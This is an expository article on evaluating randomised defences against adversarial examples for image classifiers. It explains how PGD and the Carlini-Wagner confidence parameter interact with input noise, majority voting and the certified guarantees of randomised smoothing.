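# Evaluating randomised defences against adversarial examples: gradient obfuscation and the confidence parameter of the Carlini-Wagner attack

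## How gradient attacks work and what randomness changes

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Images are the usual test case, and a change to the pixels that a person would not notice is often enough to turn a correct label into an incorrect one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a deployed model but not the model itself.

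Randomised defences add noise, drop some of the network's units or transform the image at random, so that the attacker cannot prepare an input for one fixed network. Many of these defences held up well against standard attacks but did much worse once attackers took the randomness into account. Two faults in the testing can produce that pattern. The attack may follow gradients too noisy to be useful, or it may stop as soon as the input crosses the classifier's decision boundary, where the next random draw can easily make the classification correct again. The widely used Carlini-Wagner attack stops this early when its confidence parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) is left at the default value of zero.

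### The attacker and the distance budget

A classifier takes an image $x$, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score for each class, called the logit and written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label $t$.

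Whether a defence works depends on who is attacking it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that every defence should come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, no experiment could contradict the defence's claims. Evaluators usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence. This assumption is reasonable because designs leak. Since Kerckhoffs in the 1880s, security engineers have preferred to keep a small, replaceable key secret and to assume that everything else is public.

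Random numbers can serve as that key. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness chosen fresh at each classification as a legitimate secret, provided the attacker knows its distribution. They reject a single fixed random vector added to the network's output, since an attacker could compare the observed output with the expected one and subtract the difference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) follow the same rule in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) does too, assuming an attacker who can read the weights but cannot access the seeds.

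The attacker's capabilities usually amount to a limit on distance. Two measures dominate:

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2},\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|.$$

An $L_2$ budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. An $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel value but not the number of values changed. A common $L_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, is 0.031, or 8/256 of the brightness range. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so changing them all by 0.031 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7. Very large budgets are meaningless because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

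After choosing a distance measure, evaluators can measure robustness in two ways. They can fix the budget, search within it for the highest loss, and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right. Or they can search for the smallest change that causes an error and report the average distance. The standard attacks are PGD for a fixed budget and Carlini-Wagner for the smallest change.

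Random testing is no substitute for either. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker can use gradients to search for one directly.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, which direction of change would make the correct label less likely. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full budget $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

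$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss of the network with weights $\theta$ on the correct label $y$, and $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the permitted set $x+\mathcal S$. For an $L_\infty$ budget, it clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart from several others, keeping the best result.

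Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and how tight the bound is depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3. An attack with 40 steps of size 0.01 from one starting point reduced its accuracy to 93.2%, and an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced it to 89.3%. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the one-step FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

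They also had some reason to think that PGD gets close. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their networks were deterministic. If the network changes between steps, the gradient at step $k$ is computed on a different network from the one used at step $k+1$, so evidence from a fixed loss surface does not apply.

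### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed their attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They start from the problem an attacker would ideally solve: find the smallest change $\delta$ such that the classifier labels $x+\delta$ as the target $t$ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The condition on the label is too irregular for gradient methods, so they replace it with a penalty. Their $L_2$ attack minimises

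$$\big\|x'-x\big\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x'),\qquad x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big),$$

over a new variable $w$, with

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The change of variables keeps pixel values in the valid range. Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, $x'$ lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, so the optimiser can vary $w$ without constraint or clipping.

The function $f$ compares the target's logit with the largest of the others. The margin, $Z(x')_t-\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i$, is positive when the attack succeeds. $f$ equals minus the margin until the margin reaches $\kappa$, and is constant beyond that. Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidate functions and found that the quality of the result differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did worst. Its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ around the original image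 and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single weight $c$ could suit the whole path between them, whereas differences between logits change much more evenly.

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to staying close to the original image. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser stays near the original and never changes the label, while too large a value makes it reach a wrong label with too little weight on distance. The attacker finds $c$ by binary search, lowering it after each successful optimisation run and raising it after each failure, and keeps the closest adversarial example found. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each.

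The attack found adversarial examples for every image tested on distilled networks. With a randomly chosen target, the average $L_2$ distance on MNIST rose only from 1.76 without distillation to 2.2 with it. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, nearly double but still a small change to an image. Distillation had mostly disabled the earlier attacks because it made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. The softmax then gave almost all the probability to one class, and the gradient became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero.

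Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa=0$ for these experiments. Suppose the target's logit is 5.0 and the best rival's is 4.9, a margin of 0.1. With $\kappa=0$, $f$ is zero and flat at this point, so only the distance term affects the image, moving it back towards the original until the margin is almost zero. With $\kappa=20$, $f$ is $-0.1$ at the same point and falls by one for each further unit of margin until the margin reaches 20. The default therefore yields examples close to the decision boundary, as Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) also note in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*. A higher setting generally places them further beyond it. But $\kappa$ only sets the margin at which $f$ stops falling. Whether the solution reaches that margin depends on $c$, because the objective still penalises extra distance.

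### What kappa was for

On a fixed network that the attacker can inspect, a margin of 0.1 works as well as a margin of 20. Carlini and Wagner introduced $\kappa$ for attackers who build an example on one network and use it against another. Adversarial examples often transfer, even between networks trained on different data. A defence therefore has to stop transfer as well as direct attacks. Otherwise, the attacker can build examples on a network that is easier to attack and use them against the defended one.

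Their experiment used two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They built adversarial examples on one, with $\kappa$ running from 0 to 40, and tested them on the other. The share that transferred rose linearly up to $\kappa=20$ and then levelled off near 100%. When they replaced the receiving network with a distilled one, transfer still reached 100%, but only at $\kappa=40$. The margin an attacker needs therefore depends on how much the two networks differ. It is also measured in the source network's logits, and training can increase their scale a hundredfold, as distillation did.

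These transfer rates don't account for the larger distortion that a higher margin normally requires. Images with a margin of at least 20 are a subset of those with a margin of at least zero, so the nearest of them can't be closer to the original. Under a fixed distortion budget, the attacker may be unable to reach the higher margin. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss within their MNIST budget and compared the ordinary setting with $\kappa=50$. The higher setting lowered their network's accuracy from 94.0% to 93.9% under direct attack, and from 97.0% to 96.4% on examples built on an independently trained copy. The tiny gain from the direct attack is what one would expect on a deterministic network. The transferred attack gained far less than Carlini and Wagner's experiment might suggest, probably because of the budget and because the network was adversarially trained,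 which Mądry and colleagues found to reduce transfer.

### A defence as a distribution over networks

A randomised defence draws random numbers $r$ from a distribution $\mathcal R$ each time it classifies an input $x$, and returns the label $h(x;r)$. Once $r$ is fixed, the defence is an ordinary deterministic network. The defence is therefore a distribution over networks, and its output for a given input is a distribution over labels. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) defines it as a probability measure over network parameters, and includes a proof that randomisation brings no benefit on unattacked inputs.

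The random numbers can enter at several places:

- **Input.** The system adds noise to the image, or resizes, crops or otherwise transforms it, before the network sees it.
- **Activations.** The system drops or perturbs the values that pass between layers.
- **Weights.** The parameters themselves carry noise, drawn afresh for each classification.
- **Choice of model.** The system holds several trained networks and picks one at random. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) studies these mixtures.

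The mathematics is the same for the attacker in all four cases. Each random draw gives a slightly different network with a slightly different decision boundary. The attacker computes gradients on some draws to build an example, which the defence then classifies on another draw. This is the same setup as Carlini and Wagner's transfer experiment, except that the second network is drawn at classification time. The confidence parameter, which was invented for transfer, is therefore also relevant to randomised networks.

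### Four meanings of accuracy under attack

An adversarial example either works or doesn't against a deterministic network, but against a randomised one it works on some random draws and not on others. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) therefore extends the definitions of accuracy and error to include the classifier's own randomness. Let $p$ be the probability that the defence correctly labels a particular attacked input on a fresh draw, meaning a draw the attack did not use to build or select the example. "Accuracy under attack" can then mean four things.

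With *one draw*, the evaluator classifies each input once, and each result is correct with probability $p$. Over a large test set, the random variation mostly averages out.

The evaluator estimates $p$ by classifying the same input many times and averaging the results. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) builds its theory on this quantity. It defines the loss as the expected error over the classifier's randomness, and the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises this loss.

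A majority-vote defence classifies the input on several draws and returns the most common label. Voting makes an input safer if the classifier is right on most draws, but easier to attack if it is wrong on most of them.

*The worst of $n$ attempts.* The attacker submits the same input $n$ times and needs only one error. If the draws are independent, the defence gets every attempt right with probability $p^n$, and so it fails at least once with probability

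$$1-p^n.$$

An input that fails on 10% of draws, so that $p=0.9$, fails at least once in 20 independent attempts with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, about 88%. The evaluator who reports the average would call this input 90% safe. The table gives all four figures for three inputs, assuming for simplicity that all wrong draws give the same wrong label.

| Chance that the defence is correct | $p=0.99$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.4$ |
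|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 99% | 90% | 40% |
| Average over draws | 99% | 90% | 40% |
| Majority vote of five draws | over 99.9% | 99% | 32% |
| All of 20 single-draw attempts | 82% | 12% | under 0.1% |

If the defence returns a vote of five draws and the attacker tries 20 times, the input with $p=0.9$ still has about a 16% chance of producing at least one error.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. They measured it on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. For each CIFAR-10 test image they classified 100,000 noisy copies, grouped the results into votes of various sizes, and compared the accuracy with that of a version that reused the same noise every time.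 The fixed version's accuracy stayed level however often the attacker tried, because a deterministic network gives the same output for the same input. The randomised version's accuracy fell below it in every setting, even with votes of 100 copies. The test images had no optimised perturbation, so the experiment measures the effect of repetition alone and doesn't show how well a gradient attack would work.

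Lucas and colleagues fixed the random seeds of three defences and ran PGD against the fixed and random versions of each. Smoothing had the same robust accuracy in both versions once the vote covered about five noisy copies of the image. A defence that refines noisy images with an energy-based model, a network that also scores how natural an image looks, performed almost identically in both. The third defence, which cleans images with a diffusion model, lost part of its measured robustness when its noise was fixed. Lucas and colleagues conclude that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defence. The diffusion result supports that conclusion less clearly than the other two, because the drop could mean either that fresh noise protects the classifier or that it hampers the attack.

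*Randomization matters* seems to point the other way, since it proves that some mixture of classifiers has lower worst-case adversarial risk than any deterministic classifier. The two positions are compatible because they use different measures. In the proof, the attacker gets one try and maximises the expected error over draws. An attacker who has unlimited tries and needs only one success will get it within $n$ tries with probability $1-p^n$, where $p$ is the chance that a single try fails. An input that fails on 10% of draws, for example, fails three times running with probability 0.1%. An attacker who must succeed every time is worse off against a randomised defence, because such an input still fails on some draws, whereas an input that works against a fixed network always works.

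A defender can also take the majority vote over random numbers that are sampled once, in advance, and reused for every input, as *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes. The resulting classifier is deterministic, and with enough samples its adversarial loss is, with high probability, closely related to that of the randomised original. An attacker then gains nothing by repeating an input, and the evaluator has a fixed classifier to attack.

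### Obfuscated gradients

Randomness can also make adversarial examples harder to find. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences that give a gradient attack no useful gradient to follow, although adversarial examples still exist. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients depend on random numbers drawn at test time, so an attacker who relies on a single draw misjudges the true direction. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws before each step. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times. The computation then behaves like an extremely deep network, and the gradient becomes too small or too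 large to use. All three kinds can leave warning signs in an evaluation, such as an attack that fails even with an unlimited distance budget.

An attack can also follow accurate gradients and still stop too soon. Averaging over random draws does not prevent this on its own. With $\kappa$ at zero, the attack stops where the averaged margin is close to zero, so the example succeeds on some draws and fails on others.

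## Voting over noisy copies of the input: region-based classification and randomised smoothing

If an attack stops at the decision boundary, a little noise can return its example to the correct class. A defender can exploit this without changing the network by classifying many noisy copies of each input and returning the most common label. Region-based classification used experiments to show that this vote helps. Randomised smoothing later provided a mathematical guarantee for the vote, which holds within a stated distance of the input whatever value of $\kappa$ an attacker chooses.

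### Region-based classification

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, first measured how a network labels the points near adversarial examples on MNIST. They took one test image of a zero and ran three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack on it, for $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and $L_0$ distance ($L_0$ counts the changed pixels), once for each of the nine wrong digits. They then sampled 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each adversarial example and recorded the network's labels. For most of the adversarial examples, the network labelled the majority of the points as zeros, the true label, and it did so for nearly all the points around the original image. A single starting image is weak evidence, but their later attack results on 100 images are consistent with this result.

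The defence applies the same procedure to every input. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values, it draws 1,000 points uniformly from

$$B(x,r)=\{y\in[0,1]^n:\ |y_j-x_j|\le r \text{ for every } j\},$$

labels each with the ordinary network and takes a majority vote. Cao and Gong call $r$ the length of the hypercube, although its side is $2r$ wherever it doesn't run into the limits of the pixel range.

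If $r$ is too small, the cube around an adversarial example stays inside the wrong class's region and the vote returns the same wrong label, but if $r$ is too large, the cube around an ordinary image extends into other classes' regions. Cao and Gong start at zero and raise $r$ in steps of 0.01 for as long as the vote is at least as accurate as the plain network on 5,000 unattacked validation images. They keep the last value that passes, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unattacked test images was 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, both with and without the vote.

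A vote has no gradient, so Cao and Gong built their adversarial examples on the plain network and tested them against the vote. Their attacker knows everything about the defence, but the attack is a transfer attack, which is what Carlini and Wagner introduced $\kappa$ for. The next table gives the success rates for 100 images per dataset and nine targets per image, with $\kappa=0$ for the Carlini-Wagner attacks. JSMA is an older attack that changes one or two pixels at a time by a large amount.

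| Targeted attack | Success against the vote, MNIST | Success against the vote, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 19.1% | 6.3% |
| FGSM | 11% | 50% |
| JSMA | 53% | 78% |

All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded every time against the plain network. FGSM succeeded against it only 38% of the time on MNIST, but its success rate against the vote was roughly fifty times that of the $L_2$ attack. Cao and Gong suggest that the cruder attacks add more noise and so end up further from the boundary, which would also explain why the vote most easily undoes attacks that find the smallest possible change.

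They then raised $\kappa$. On MNIST the $L_2$ attack reached 100% success against the vote at a $\kappa$ of about 20, with 70% more distortion than at $\kappa=0$. On CIFAR-10 full success took twice the distortion. Using a single $\kappa$ for all images overstates the distortion needed, because many images need less margin. Cao and Gong also searched values of $\kappa$ up to 40 and kept the closest successful example for each image and target. Success was again 100% on both datasets. The average $L_2$ distance was 2.65 on MNIST, compared with 2.01 for the plain network, and 0.26 compared with 0.18 on CIFAR-10. By this measure, an attacker must add about a third more distortion on MNIST and somewhat under half more on CIFAR-10 to defeat the vote. That is a real benefit, since the defence doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, but it is far smaller than a success rate of 0.2% would suggest.

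Cao and Gong object that the 100% figure is too high because some of the MNIST examples at $\kappa=20$ no longer look like the original digit to a person, such as a 2 pushed towards a 9. They don't say how many examples this affects, and the objection is weaker against the image-by-image search, which needed less distortion.

Cao and Gong also designed an attack specifically for the vote. It takes a finished adversarial example with $\kappa=0$ and multiplies its perturbation by a constant, which moves the image further along the same straight line. Its best success rate was 64% on MNIST, with the perturbation doubled, and 85% on CIFAR-10, with the perturbation multiplied by 2.8. Larger factors did worse because the image passed through the target class and into another one. Their introduction gives 64% as the limit for adapted attacks on MNIST, but the attack with $\kappa=20$ in the same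 paper always succeeds, and with a smaller perturbation on average. Scaling keeps the direction that the optimiser chose for reaching the boundary with a small perturbation, whereas a higher $\kappa$ makes the optimiser look for a direction in which the target class's lead keeps growing.

### A simple model of margin against noise

A stylised model shows why success can jump from almost nothing to 100% as $\kappa$ rises. Suppose the attack reaches a margin of exactly $\kappa$ on the noise-free image. Suppose also that adding noise to the image lowers the margin by $b$ on average and spreads it around that average in a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The margin on one noisy copy is then $\kappa-b+s\xi$, where $\xi$ is a standard normal random number. The copy fools the network if this is positive, which has probability

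$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa-b}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A vote over many copies goes wrong when this probability exceeds one half, so when $\kappa$ exceeds $b$. The table takes $b=1.5$ and $s=1$, values chosen only for illustration.

| $\kappa$ | One noisy copy is fooled | A vote of 101 copies is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | under 0.1% |
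| 1 | 31% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting makes the defence's performance drop sharply around $b$ instead of declining gradually. It makes the defence look almost perfect below $b$ but worse than a single noisy copy above it. An evaluator who tests only at $\kappa=0$ sees the near-perfect performance and can't tell how much higher $\kappa$ must be to reach the drop.

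This argument requires $b$ to be positive. If the boundary were flat, noise would spread the margin without lowering its average, and the network would still misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an example on the boundary. Cao and Gong's results rule that out for their networks, since the vote corrected nearly all of the $L_2$ examples. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance to the nearest change of label in 1,000 random directions on CIFAR-10, and in 784 directions and their opposites on MNIST. From an example built with $\kappa=0$, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. The wrong class must therefore occupy only a narrow region around such an example, so random noise mostly lands outside it.

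In a real network $b$ and $s$ differ from image to image and depend on the scale of the logits, so the $\kappa$ of about 20 that Cao and Gong needed on MNIST is a poor guide to the value needed for another network. A real attack may also fall short of its target margin. Similar reasoning applies when the defence adds noise inside the network, but the attack then also has to optimise through the noise.

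### OptMargin: asking for robustness to noise directly

Raising $\kappa$ is an indirect way to survive noise. The attacker asks for a large lead at one point and hopes that enough of it is left at the points nearby. He and colleagues' attack, OptMargin, puts those nearby points into the objective instead:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ell_i(x'),\qquad \ell_i(x')=\max\Big(-\kappa,\ Z(x'+v_i)_y-\max_{j\ne y}Z(x'+v_i)_j\Big).$$

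Here $y$ is the correct label. Nineteen of the shifts $v_i$ are random vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, and the last is zero, so that the example also fools the plain network. He and colleagues leave $\kappa$ at zero, so the network need only just misclassify each copy, but it must misclassify all twenty. They also keep the same shifts throughout the optimisation, which makes it more stable than drawing new ones at each step.

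They compared OptMargin with the Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa=0$ and $\kappa=40$, on ordinary networks and on networks trained with PGD adversarial examples. Each cell below gives the share of images for which the attack found an adversarial example, followed by the average root-mean-square change in pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 on MNIST and from 0 to 255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | $\kappa=0$ | OptMargin | $\kappa=40$ |
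|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 100%, 0.073 | 100%, 0.158 | 100%, 0.214 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100%, 0.088 | 100%, 0.168 | 28%, 0.391 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100%, 0.82 | 100%, 1.13 | 100%, 2.86 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 100%, 3.83 | 100%, 4.08 | 73%, 37.4 |

The success rates at $\kappa=40$ are low partly because the official implementation returns nothing if it can't reach the requested margin, even when it has found an image that the network misclassifies by a smaller margin.

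On 100 test images per dataset, a region-based vote over 100 points correctly classified 95% of the $\kappa=0$ examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, but only 1% and 5% of the OptMargin examples. Combining the vote with adversarial training did little better against OptMargin, at 10% and 5%. A preliminary test on 450 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, showed a similar pattern, with 64% accuracy at $\kappa=0$ and 16% under OptMargin. OptMargin runs the network on 20 copies at each step, fewer than the 100 that the defender uses for a single classification, but the slowest attacks still took about eight minutes per image.

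He and colleagues left $\kappa=40$ out of the test against the vote because of its high distortion and low success. Their results therefore show that OptMargin beats the vote and needs less distortion than a very high $\kappa$. They don't show that it needs less than a well-chosen $\kappa$, and He and colleagues say that intermediate values would improve both success and distortion. Cao and Gong's search over $\kappa$ gives a rough comparison. In its untargeted form, which also included DeepFool, another minimum-distortion attack, beating the vote took 17% more distortion than beating the plain network on MNIST and 73% more on CIFAR-10. OptMargin's distortion was 116% and 37% higher, respectively, than at $\kappa=0$. The networks differ, so these figures can't rank the two methods, but they give no reason to think that a search over $\kappa$ is much weaker than OptMargin.

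OptMargin examples can still often be told apart from unattacked images. He and colleagues trained a small network to do this, using the distances to the decision boundary in many directions and the classes on the other side. This detector was right 90.4% of the time on the ordinary MNIST network. They leave open whether an attack designed against it could also imitate the surroundings of unattacked images.

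### From a vote to a guarantee

Region-based classification defends against the attacks that someone has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a vote of the same kind resists every attack up to a certain $L_2$ distance. They replace the uniform noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and define the smoothed classifier as

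$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $f$ is the ordinary network, called the base classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for this construction with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had improved it, but both results understated the distance.

Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ labels a noisy copy of $x$ as class A with probability $p > 1/2$. An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ also moves the centre of the noisy copies by $\delta$. The guarantee depends on $f$ only through $p$, so it must hold for every network that labels noisy copies of $x$ as A with probability $p$, including the one most vulnerable to this shift.

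To find that network, compare the two clouds point by point. At a point $z$, the density of the moved cloud divided by the density of the original one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)-\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which increases in the direction of $\delta$. The share of A in the moved cloud is smallest when the A labels all lie as far back as possible, opposite to $\delta$, where the moved cloud is thinnest. The least favourable network is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to $\delta$.

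Only the noise along $\delta$ now matters, and in that direction it is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a share $p$ of the original cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary has to stand $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in front of $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. When the centre moves forward by $\|\delta\|_2$, the share of A drops to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

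This stays above one half, and the vote stays with A, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and $R$ is 0.32. If 99% of the noisy copies agree, the radius is 0.58, and if only 60% do, it is 0.06. With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues obtain $R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up. Setting $p_B$ to its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, recovers the simpler formula.

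The expression has the same form as the stylised model of margin and noise, but the theorem doesn't need the model's assumption about how noise affects the margin. It holds for any $f$, whatever its architecture, even if $f$ is itself random. It also doesn't involve an attack, so there is no $\kappa$ for an evaluator to set wrongly.

The uniform noise of region-based classification also supports a guarantee, though a weak one. If a cube of side $2r$ isn't cut off at the limits of the pixel range, shifting it by $\delta$ moves at most a fraction $\|\delta\|_1/2r$ of its volume outside the original cube, where $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The probability $p$ of class A falls by at most that fraction, so class A still wins the vote while $\|\delta\|_1<2r(p-\tfrac12)$. With Cao and Gong's $r$ of 0.3 and complete agreement among the copies, the guarantee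 covers only changes that total less than 0.3 over the whole image. The Carlini-Wagner examples on their plain MNIST network had an average $L_2$ distance of 2.01, and the $L_1$ distance is never smaller than the $L_2$ distance. Their vote resisted most of these examples although no guarantee covered them, and a modest increase in $\kappa$ defeated it.

### Sampling error, abstention and distances beyond the radius

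Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their certification procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 new copies to estimate how common it is. The second batch has to be new because the class may have been the most common in the first batch partly by luck. The procedure then uses the count from the second batch to compute a lower limit on $p$ that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If the limit is above one half, it returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

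The certified radius depends heavily on the number of copies. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on $p$ is about 0.897 and the radius at $\sigma=0.25$ is 0.316, close to the ideal 0.32. If 90 of 100 agree, the limit is only about 0.775 and the radius shrinks to 0.19. Sampling also limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 here, even when all 100,000 copies agree. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on their hardware.

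Ordinary prediction is faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The system abstains when the votes for the two leading classes are too close to separate. On unattacked ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common with a perturbation just inside the radius, which can reduce the correct class's share to barely more than one half. The ideal vote is then still right, but a practical system usually abstains. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the application. An image filter might send the doubtful cases to a person, but abstaining in front of a stop sign is a problem for a self-driving car.

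At the setting Cohen and colleagues used, each prediction also has a probability of up to 0.1% of returning a class other than the ideal vote's. That limit applies to each request separately, so repetition helps the attacker here too. In the worst case the limit allows, submitting the same image 1,000 times produces at least one such error with a probability of about 63%. Reusing one set of pre-drawn noise prevents this, but the attacker can then search for images on which that set gives the wrong answer. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* proves that the number of pre-drawn samples needed to keep the vote's adversarial loss close to the original's grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

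The theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations longer than $R$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $R$ is the largest radius that can be certified from the class probabilities alone, because for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same probabilities fails. For a linear base classifier, an error always exists just outside the radius. A neural network may be robust to larger perturbations, but only attacks can show how much larger. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A method that uses more information about the base classifier, for instance by also sampling from a second noise distribution, can sometimes prove a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier.

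### How much accuracy can be certified

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that distance. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images. For each radius, the table gives the best noise level and the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images at that noise level.

| $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best $\sigma$ |
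|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

A distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so every gain at long distances lowers accuracy at short ones and on unattacked images. The base network also has to be trained on noisy images, which Cao and Gong's much milder noise didn't require. Soon afterwards, training it on adversarial examples as well raised the certified accuracy to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and to 20% at 3.0.

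These figures are $L_2$ distances, and they become much smaller when converted to $L_\infty$, the measure most attack evaluations use. If each of $d$ pixel values changes by $\epsilon$, the $L_2$ distance is $\epsilon\sqrt d$. An $L_2$ radius of 0.32 on CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072, therefore covers an $L_\infty$ change of only 0.006, about a fifth of the usual budget of 0.031. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers an $L_\infty$ change of only a third of one brightness level. Other commonly used noise distributions have the same problem in high dimensions.

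The prospects are better for $L_1$ distance. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reports that uniform noise gives certified ImageNet accuracies of 55% at an $L_1$ radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 48% and 14% for the earlier method based on Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 70% and 18%, compared with 61% and 3%.

### Whether randomness itself can add robustness

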